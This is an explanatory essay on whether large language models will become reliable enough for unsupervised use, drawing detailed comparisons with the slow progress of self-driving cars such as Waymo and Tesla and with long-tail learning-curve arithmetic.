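# Will large language models become reliable, or stall as self-driving cars did?

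## What is being asked, and what does "reliable" mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, and now often images, to produce text, code and actions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. These models can write working software and pass professional examinations, but they also make mistakes, some of them on easy tasks, so people who depend on the output usually check it. Self-driving cars went through a similar stage. In the 2010s, prototypes drove well on most roads and developers promised driverless cars within a few years, but for a long time a person had to sit behind the wheel in case the software failed. Since 2022, researchers and ordinary users have asked whether language models will become reliable enough to work without such supervision or will continue to need it.

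### Language models and agents

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages in building a model. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled way of behaving. In post-training, developers give it one by showing it good answers to imitate and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers, each answer is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

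For about a decade, most progress came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues explain that more recently a growing share has come from post-training, the second stage of training, and from giving a model more computing power each time someone uses it. A "reasoning" model uses that power to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Two generations of models may therefore differ in size, in post-training or in how long they work on a question, so no single number can describe the difference between them.

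An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Ordinary software passes the model's choices to the tools and returns the results to the model. A chatbot's false statement has no effect until someone reads it, but an agent can send a customer the wrong refund before anyone sees the mistake.

### Who first compared language models with cars

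Five months before ChatGPT came out, alyssavance (2022) asked in *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, why language and image models were advancing so fast while self-driving cars seemed stuck in testing. Google had started its self-driving project thirteen years earlier. The proposed answer was that researchers grade models on average performance, whereas a self-driving car has to match people's worst-case performance.

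At the end of December 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Is ChatGPT Really a “Code Red” for Google Search?*, tried several chatbots as search engines and got a wrong description of a film and made-up survey figures. He wrote that outliers, situations too unusual for the software to handle, had kept driverless cars from moving beyond demonstrations, and he expected "a rough ride" for chatbots too. Six weeks later an error by Google's new chatbot reduced the value of its parent company by about $100 billion. Marcus (2023), in *Oops! How Google bombed, while doing pretty much exactly the same thing*, pointed out that one could have dismissed worries about driverless cars in 2016 in the same terms as worries about chatbots in 2023. Seven years and roughly $100 billion of investment had not removed the cars' errors. He thought engineers would eventually fix the problems, but doubted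 that it would be soon.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, similarly called reliability "the single biggest obstacle" to making the models truly useful. He was talking with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Alan Thompson published the transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever said the models already had many of the abilities people wanted but could not show them every time. He expected a lot of progress on this within two years.

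His remark about cars comes from another conversation, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the listing for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023) dates to 27 March. According to Patel's transcript, *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly what a person can. Sutskever would not give a number. He said that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate the time it needs. To keep himself grounded, he thought of a Tesla, which looked as if it could do everything but still had "a long way to go in terms of reliability". He said language models might be in a similar place. Patel then asked him to suppose that they had created little economic value by 2030, and to explain why. Sutskever again pointed to reliability, saying people would "still have to look over the answers and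 double-check everything". He added more than once that he did not think this likely.

Marcus was more critical when he spoke with Ian Bremmer of GZERO Media, before GPT-5 existed. He called language models arguably the most versatile AI technique ever developed and the least reliable one ever to go mainstream. He expected almost all valuable uses to need a human in the loop for the near future.

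By then the public question was how much better GPT-5 would be than GPT-4. If it was a huge leap, the future would look very different. If it was only slightly better, language models might end up like self-driving cars that drive tolerably well but that nobody dares to sleep in on the way to work. Some people added a third possibility, that the errors would remain and users would learn to live with them, as chip makers live with the faulty chips on every wafer. Chip makers can do that because they test each chip before they sell it, so the third possibility depends on how easily someone can test a model's output.

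This way of putting the question makes the answer depend heavily on one release, GPT-5, which got a mixed reception when it arrived in August 2025. It also confuses a leap in what a model can do with being reliable enough that its user can sleep while it works.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time, and researchers usually measure it by average success on a test. Reliability is the extent to which the model does what people expect every time and despite small changes, gives warning when it may fail, and causes limited harm when it does.

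*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses a stricter engineering definition, under which a system is reliable if it performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. Anyone who claims that a system is reliable has to say what counts as a failure, who will use the system and where, and what evidence supports the claim. If the developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the affected parts need new tests. A system that detects a gap in its own reasoning and hands the case to a person has worked correctly under this definition, although the same behaviour would count as a wrong answer in an ordinary accuracy score.

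*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car making. Consistency means getting the same result when the agent repeats a task. Robustness means coping with a reworded instruction or a tool that times out. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety concerns how much damage its failures do.

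Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how misleading an average success rate can be. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, score the task as (2*p* − 1)², and average the scores over all tasks. Two agents could each succeed on 90% of their runs across ten tasks but score differently. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth scores 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64. A manager who knows which task the first agent fails can leave it unsupervised on the other nine, but would need to supervise the second agent on all ten.

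By this measure, an agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent. Consistency and average success also converge when success is very high. At an average success rate of 99.9%, the consistency score cannot fall below 0.996. The distinction is most useful for models that succeed often but well short of always.

Engineers count high success rates in nines, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical office that uses a model 50 times a day.

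| Nines | Success rate | Failures per 10,000 uses | At 50 uses a day, a failure comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1,000 | five times a day |
| 2 | 99% | 100 | every 2 days |
| 3 | 99.9% | 10 | every 20 days |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1 | every 200 days |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.1 | every 5½ years |

Going from one nine to two removes 900 failures in every 10,000 uses, and the office would notice within a day or two. It might take most of a year to notice the step from three nines to four, which removes only nine. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, calls this progression the "march of nines".

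The number of nines depends on what counts as one use. *Humans are very reliable agents* puts American drivers at about one death per 100 million miles and guesses that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which comes to one fatal decision in ten billion, or ten nines. Counted by the mile, the same drivers have eight. Some readers of the post objected that few of those decisions are matters of life and death and that a driver can usually correct a bad one with the next. Others gave part of the credit to the engineers who design roads and vehicles. These are fair objections to the figure, and they suggest that much of human reliability comes from having time to notice a mistake and room to recover from it.

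### Two meanings of "stall"

A line of models could stall because it stops improving, so that each version fails as often as the last. It could also keep improving, but too slowly to reach unattended use, in which the system acts without a person watching or checking each result. Evidence that models are still improving does not rule out this second kind of stall. Suppose a model fails at one task in ten and each year's version halves the failure rate. Most people would call that rapid progress, but reaching one failure in 10,000 tasks would take about ten years. If the rate fell tenfold each year, it would take three.

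The people who first drew the comparison with cars were worried about the second kind. The LessWrong post said that future AI would surely reach human levels of reliability, with each extra nine of reliability taking about another unit of engineering effort. Marcus expected the errors to disappear eventually, and Sutskever feared only that reliability might prove harder than expected. They disagreed about how long it would take. Self-driving cars kept improving through the years of disappointment, and Waymo now carries passengers without a driver.

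The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, describes a state of this second kind, in which developers could reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. The field changes a lot in a year, so that judgement needs testing against newer measurements. The test requires a date and a level of reliability. Patel's question supplied the date, 2030, but the level needed varies enormously from one job to another.

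### How reliable is reliable enough?

Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They think coding assistants spread so widely despite their errors because programmers can catch mistakes by reading the suggested code before running it. At the other extreme, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

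Jobs that seem harmless can also demand high reliability. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day. *Humans are very reliable agents* uses the rarity of news stories about offensive remarks by staff to estimate that a chatbot could make such a remark to only one in 2.5 billion customers if it were to match them. The estimate depends on a guess about how many incidents reach the news. But the author had worked on AI for the chain's drive-through, where the language model could not generate any text and people approved every spoken line in advance.

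When money can make good the loss from an error, a firm can calculate how reliable a model must be before it should stop checking outputs. Suppose an uncaught error costs $1,000 and a perfect check costs $5 per output. Skipping the check saves money on average only if fewer than 1 output in 200 is wrong, because $5 is 1/200 of $1,000. Checking 10,000 outputs costs $50,000. A model with two nines (99% correct) makes 100 errors in those outputs, which would cost $100,000 unchecked, so the firm does better to check. A model with three nines (99.9% correct) makes ten errors, which would cost $10,000, so the firm does better to stop checking.

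The break-even error rate is the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. With the same $5 check, a $20 mistake gives a threshold of 1 in 4, which a model with one nine already beats. A $1 million mistake gives 1 in 200,000, which requires more than five nines. A weaker check raises the threshold because it catches fewer errors for the same price, even though the outputs are no safer. If it catches only half of the errors, and each error costs $1,000, it is worth its $5 only when at least 1 output in 100 is wrong.

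*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment with this rule in which one AI model reviewed drafts by another. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average if the error rate was above 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. It nearly always checked either the whole draft or none of it, and it switched from none to all close to the break-even rate. Few offices know the equivalent times and error rate for their own work.

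The arithmetic doesn't work when no payment can undo the harm. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard limit rather than including it in their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

Where the arithmetic does hold, having a model mark its doubtful outputs can save more money than adding another nine. If all 100 errors from the model with two nines fall among 1,000 outputs that it marks as doubtful, the firm can check only those and catch every error for $5,000. The model with three nines and no warnings still costs the firm $10,000.

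## Did self-driving cars stall?

For about ten years self-driving cars stalled in the second sense: they kept improving, but not fast enough for people to stop supervising them. Developers missed almost every date they set in the 2010s, and several gave up. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, kept going and now gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week in cars with no driver. It operates these cars only in certain cities, and since November 2026 it has not carried passengers on freeways in any of them. Nobody yet sells a car that can drive everywhere without a person watching it.

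### The promised dates

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a self-driving van, Navlab, in 1986. In 1995 a later version traveled from Pittsburgh to San Diego and steered itself for 98% of the way. The researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes, and steered the other 50 miles or so. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about 7 miles of a course of more than 140. Five vehicles finished a similar course a year later. Google hired engineers from the leading teams when it started its self-driving car project in 2009.

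By the end of 2010 Google's cars had driven ten 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over. Andrej Karpathy has recalled that a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014 made him think the technology was very close. He could not have judged the car's reliability from a single ride, because a car that needs a person to take over once every 1,000 miles will still complete a 20-mile demonstration without help 98 times out of 100.

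Executives made their forecasts in the same years.

| Year | Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive that year |
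| 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels will carry paying passengers in 2021 | Ford never launched them |
| 2017 | General Motors | Its Cruise unit will run robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Cruise opened a small service in San Francisco in 2022 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides came in 2025, with safety staff on board |

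In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee assigned to watch the road had been looking at a phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Argo AI, which had billions of dollars from Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022, and Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off.

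Cruise lasted a little longer. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. General Motors stopped paying for robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them.

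### The levels of automation

"Self-driving" can describe very different products. Since 2014, SAE International, an association of engineers, has published a scale that sorts them by what the person in the car still has to do.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives | Most older cars |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving | Adaptive cruise control |
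| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time and corrects mistakes | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for slow motorway traffic |
| 4 | Drives in certain areas or conditions, and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing | Waymo |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing | None |

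A higher level does not mean better driving. A Level 2 car may go hundreds of miles without a mistake, on roads where a Level 4 car can't go at all, but it is still Level 2 because a person has to catch any mistake it makes. Musk's million robotaxis were going to be ordinary Teslas, which had Level 2 software at the time and would have needed at least Level 4.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, eleven years after Google's project began. The service grew slowly at first. By May 2024 it was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and by March 2026 it was giving 500,000, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, citing the company's announcement. Weekly rides doubled about every six and a half months over that period. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported in May that Waymo hoped to reach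 1 million a week by the end of 2026. In 2018, when it ordered up to 20,000 Jaguars, Waymo had talked of a fleet that could serve a million trips a day in the early 2020s.

Waymo's growth in California has slowed lately. From the company's monthly filings with the state's utilities commission, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September. This was a record, but only 8% above the previous peak in April. Rides had fallen over the summer, while Waymo kept its cars off the freeways.

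On 1 September Waymo added Tampa, San Diego and Denver. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, counts 13 metropolitan areas in total, while Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15, probably because they divide up neighbouring cities differently. Chinese companies such as Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid robotaxis, though not in the United States.

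### How safe are the cars?

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) published an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March. Its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. On its safety data page, Waymo has since extended the comparison to June and 271 million miles. The published percentages and differences imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

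| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that were other people's fault. If each nine of reliability is a tenfold reduction in crashes, an 82% reduction is worth about three quarters of a nine and a 95% reduction about 1.3. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is based on only three crashes, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be nearly three times as high. That would still be about 85% below the human rate.

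For the human column, Waymo's researchers start with the crashes that police recorded in the same counties and official estimates of how far people drove there. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because they count each Waymo in a crash once, they also count each human-driven vehicle once, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Then they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

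This local weighting makes a big difference. In the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as they do in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is similar in the two places, so it is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix.

The researchers also adjust the human crash rate for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Counting 100 crashes for every 68 reported raises the human rate by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags are not corrected in this way.

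Waymo analyses its own crash record, which is an obvious reason for doubt, but it publishes the data, and the crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA. Earlier versions of the analysis passed peer review. In a comment that Waymo published with the June figures, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said that the consistency of the results across cities strengthened the conclusions.

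A more serious complaint is that the benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, so passengers can't use it to compare a Waymo with a careful taxi driver. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models. Even if careful drivers had only half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% below theirs.

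In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car near her school. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. Waymo used a computer model of an attentive driver for comparison, and said that such a driver would have hit her at 14. The comparison starts when the child came into view, but a careful driver might already have slowed down near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave in those conditions.

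Empty cars can't explain much of the difference. A Waymo on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to injure, which may also make the results look better. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag opens are down by the same 82%.

Waymo's data are too sparse to compare its cars with human drivers on deaths or on freeways. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had around three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo acknowledges that this is too few for a useful comparison and does not report deaths separately. It also leaves out freeways because it has not driven enough miles on them. The evidence that its cars are safer than the average driver is therefore strong only for city streets.

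### Buses, work zones and floods

Many of Waymo's failures cause no crash and so don't appear in these figures. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to, and then set off again while the lights were still flashing. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. A recall for a software fault generally means updating the cars' software, which Waymo had already done.

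Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. By late January the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations, some of them after the recall, and Blad reports nine in Atlanta. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had failed, because most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The first fix was not enough, but if Waymo is right, the problem may now be under control.

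Road works on freeways have proved harder. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 incidents in which cars drove into highway work zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). It returned to the freeways at the end of July.

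On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Until then it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

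Waymo then issued another recall, of about 4,500 cars. Eleven had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo restricted its freeway driving to avoid such closures.

Eleven errors is not many for a fleet of this size. In May Waymo said its cars went through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. If that was still true in the autumn, 11 errors in six weeks would be about one in 38,000, or between four and five nines. The rate on freeways must be worse, since many of those construction zones are on city streets, but Waymo has not said how many. California's regulator was concerned about road workers who might be standing in the closed lanes. Philip Koopman,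 a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, welcomed the ban, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". He also points out in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that Waymo needs the freeways for airport trips, a large part of the business it could win.

Flooded roads are another difficulty. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) describes how an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into floodwater in April 2026 and was swept into a creek. The car had detected the flooding and slowed, but it did not stop. As a temporary fix, Waymo kept its cars out of conditions in which faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area when heavy rain flooded streets there in November, according to *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* (Anderson,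 2026).

Several of these remedies reduce the area where the cars operate but don't improve their driving. A Level 4 service can still be useful with such limits, as long as they don't exclude too many of the trips people want to take.

### Help from a distance

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a human agent in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines, who usually answers within seconds. The agent cannot steer, and the car can reject the advice. Waymo described this arrangement to Congress in February 2026, as Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. At the time, a separate team in the United States could move a stopped car forward at walking pace, but had done so only in training.

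Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Nobody could watch that many cars at once, and Waymo doesn't ask its agents to. Instead, it relies on each car's software to detect when the car needs help. If the software doesn't recognize that a lane is closed, the car can drive into it without alerting an agent.

Waymo's cars frequently stop for remote help. In California they did so 161,824 times between July and September 2026, Hubbard reports, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Over the same period, collisions fell from 291 to 201, although the cars drove 18% more miles. California counts any contact as a collision, however slight.

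Remote agents can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. There was no crash. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, notes that five human drivers also passed the bus.

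Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. When a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked the streets. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote agents for confirmation first, and that the agents had fallen behind in answering. Fire crews and police have complained for years about robotaxis getting in their way. In July 2026 a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to prevent this (Pho 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

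### Empty miles and cost

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, 47.9% of them without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars to prepare for new areas. Empty miles bring in no fares, and the cars still need remote help on them.

Waymo does not publish its profits or losses, so outsiders can't tell whether a ride without a driver costs less to provide than a ride with one. The company raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion. An estimated $13 billion of it came from its parent, Alphabet, according to World Journal's *Waymo預估：年底付費搭乘次數可望逾百萬*. Investors clearly expect the service to become profitable eventually, but they are still financing its cars, the staff who support them and the mapping of new cities.

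### Tesla's supervised and driverless cars

Waymo began by removing the driver in one small area and then added more areas. Tesla instead sells software that drives on most roads under supervision, and it has been trying to improve the software until supervision is unnecessary. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still a Level 2 system, and the person behind the wheel remains responsible for everything the car does.

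Tesla's separate taxi service, Robotaxi, began in Austin in June 2025 with safety staff in the cars. Tesla has since removed them in most places. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that the fleet had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July 2026 and 1 million by early September. UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026) puts the total at nearly 2 million by the end of September. The service covered parts of six metropolitan areas, mainly on slower roads. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still require a safety driver in every car.

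The fleet has grown quickly. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported that in June Tesla had roughly 50 cars in Austin and Waymo more than 250, and that some customers waited over half an hour. By 17 November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless cars and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which cautions that a car on the register isn't necessarily carrying passengers. About half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. The public has been able to ride in them in Austin since September and in Dallas since 19 November.

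Two million miles is too few to show how safe Tesla's cars are. At the human crash rates that Waymo uses for Austin, human drivers would have six or seven injury crashes over that distance, and about a one-in-three chance of a serious one. Tesla could therefore avoid serious crashes for 2 million miles and still be no safer than the average driver. It had reported no notable incidents up to July, but human drivers would have had only about one injury crash in the 380,000 miles its cars had driven by then.

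Customers are still waiting for what Musk promised them in 2019. Tesla has told owners of cars with its HW3 computer, introduced that year, that the hardware cannot support unsupervised driving. In October, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the date for newer cars was the second quarter of 2027. UA.News reports that owners will first have to add their cars to the Robotaxi network, and that the cars will drive unsupervised only inside its zones.

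## Why do the last errors take longest to remove?

By 2010 Google's cars could drive 100 miles without help, so they already handled most of what happens on a road. Much of the work since then has gone into the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause most of a good system's remaining failures. Developers usually have to come across one of these situations before they can fix the failure it causes, and the rarer it is, the longer they wait. They then need a very long trial to prove that they have fixed enough of them.

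### The march of nines

Karpathy, who worked at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, explained why self-driving had taken so long in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine of reliability. Reaching 99% adds a second and 99.9% a third, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". In his five years at Tesla, the software gained two or three nines, or one every 20 to 30 months, and it still needed more.

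Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is especially wide where failures do too much harm, as in driving. He said this may not be true of many jobs. In software, a bug in a program someone made for fun hardly matters, but a bug in a commercial system could leak millions of Social Security numbers.

In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, the software trainer Gorman (2026) makes the same claim about AI agents that write code. He describes a common forecasting mistake, in which a team that took five years to reach 90% reliability assumes the last 10% will take a tenth as long, or six months. In Gorman's experience, getting from 90% to 99% is as hard as getting to 90%, so it would take another five years, and 99.9% would take five more. A product that needs 99.999% reliability is only a fifth of the way there when it reaches 90%. The missed dates of the 2010s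 fit this pattern well.

### Average and worst cases

The usual tests of AI systems show the early nines of reliability much better than the later ones. *Humans are very reliable agents*, the 2022 post that compared language models with self-driving cars, uses MNIST as an example. In this test, software reads 10,000 handwritten digits, and the best models get about 99.9% right, which leaves about ten mistakes. A handful of the images are ambiguous, so a model with three nines and one with five might get nearly the same score. Few people mind, because 99.9% is accurate enough for reading digits.

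Surgery would require far higher reliability than the post reports for any language model. The post puts the death rate from cosmetic operations on healthy patients at about 1 in 300,000. If a surgeon has 200 chances to kill the patient in each operation, a machine could make only one fatal mistake in 60 million chances to match the surgeon. The best figure the post gives for a language model is 99.997%, or one failure in about 33,000, from work at Redwood Research on worst-case behavior. The 200 chances are a guess, but even if the guess is ten times too high, the surgeon's failure rate would be about 180 times lower than the model's.

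Averages hide rare failures even when every test item is clear. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases will not include it about nine times out of ten, so a model that always fails in that situation will usually lose no marks for it. In a service with a million uses a day, the same situation will come up about 100 times a day.

A test designer can include rare cases on purpose, but only those that somebody has thought of.

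### A small model of the long tail

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a very simple learner that faces a long tail of situations, which arrive one at a time, at random. The learner remembers the right response to every situation it has seen and fails on new ones, so its failure rate after *n* examples is the chance that the next situation is new.

If a situation has frequency *f*, the chance that it comes up next without having appeared in the first *n* examples is *f*(1 − *f*)ⁿ. The failure rate is the sum of these chances over all situations.

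Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common situation is proportional to 1/*i*², so the tenth is a hundredth as common as the first. After *n* examples, the learner has probably met most situations with a frequency above 1/*n*, and there are roughly √*n* of those. The frequencies of all the rarer situations add up to roughly 1/√*n*.

To cut its failure rate tenfold, the learner has to handle ten times as many situations. The rarest of these is 100 times rarer than the rarest it could handle before, so the learner needs about 100 times as many examples.

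| Failure rate | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48 |
| 1% | 4,800 |
| 0.1% | 480,000 |
| 0.01% | 48 million |

These numbers come from a failure rate of about 0.69/√*n*, which holds when the frequencies add up to 100%. Hutter's constant is 0.89 because he treats the ranks as continuous, but each additional nine still requires 100 times as much data. In the table, 99% of the examples are needed to add the last nine.

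The factor of 100 depends on the shape of the tail. Hutter's formulas give these costs for other shapes:

| How common the situations are | Data for each further nine |
|---|---|
| Frequency falls as 1/*i*^1.5 | 1,000 times as much |
| Frequency falls as 1/*i*² | 100 times as much |
| Frequency falls as 1/*i*³ | About 32 times as much |
| Frequency falls exponentially | 10 times as much |
| 1,000 equally common situations and no others | About 2,300 more examples |

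In the bottom row, each additional nine of reliability takes the same number of extra examples, because the learner eventually sees every case. The last errors are hard to remove only if there are always rarer cases left to see. Word frequencies in text do follow a power law, as in the first three rows, but we can't tell from Hutter's model which row describes traffic or office work.

The model also gives every failure equal weight, whereas *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) separates how rare a situation is from how much it matters. If rarer situations are more dangerous, total harm falls more slowly than the number of failures. If frequency still falls as 1/*i*², but the harm from each failure grows as √*i*, then by Zhao and Ren's formula, cutting the expected harm tenfold would take 10,000 times the data instead of 100 times. A car that learns only from ordinary driving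 could get better at ordinary driving much faster than it gets safer.

### Growing data and constant time

Needing 100 times the data for every nine is compatible with Karpathy's constant amount of work per nine if the supply of data grows exponentially. If the total grows tenfold every year, it grows a hundredfold every two years, so each nine takes two years, whether it is the second or the fifth. If the total doubles every year, each nine takes about six years and eight months.

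The time Tesla would need to increase its mileage a hundredfold depends heavily on whether growth continues at the same percentage rate. According to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*, cars using Tesla's supervised software had covered just over 7 billion miles by early January 2026 and passed 10 billion that spring. At that growth rate, the total would nearly triple each year and grow a hundredfold in a little over four years. If the cars instead added a steady 9 billion miles a year, the same increase would take 110 years.

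Elon Musk said in January that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Electrek notes that his earlier figure was 6 billion. If frequencies fall as 1/*i*², going from 6 to 10 billion miles removes about 23% of the remaining failures, or a tenth of a nine. Tesla has long since passed 10 billion miles, but its customers still have to supervise their cars.

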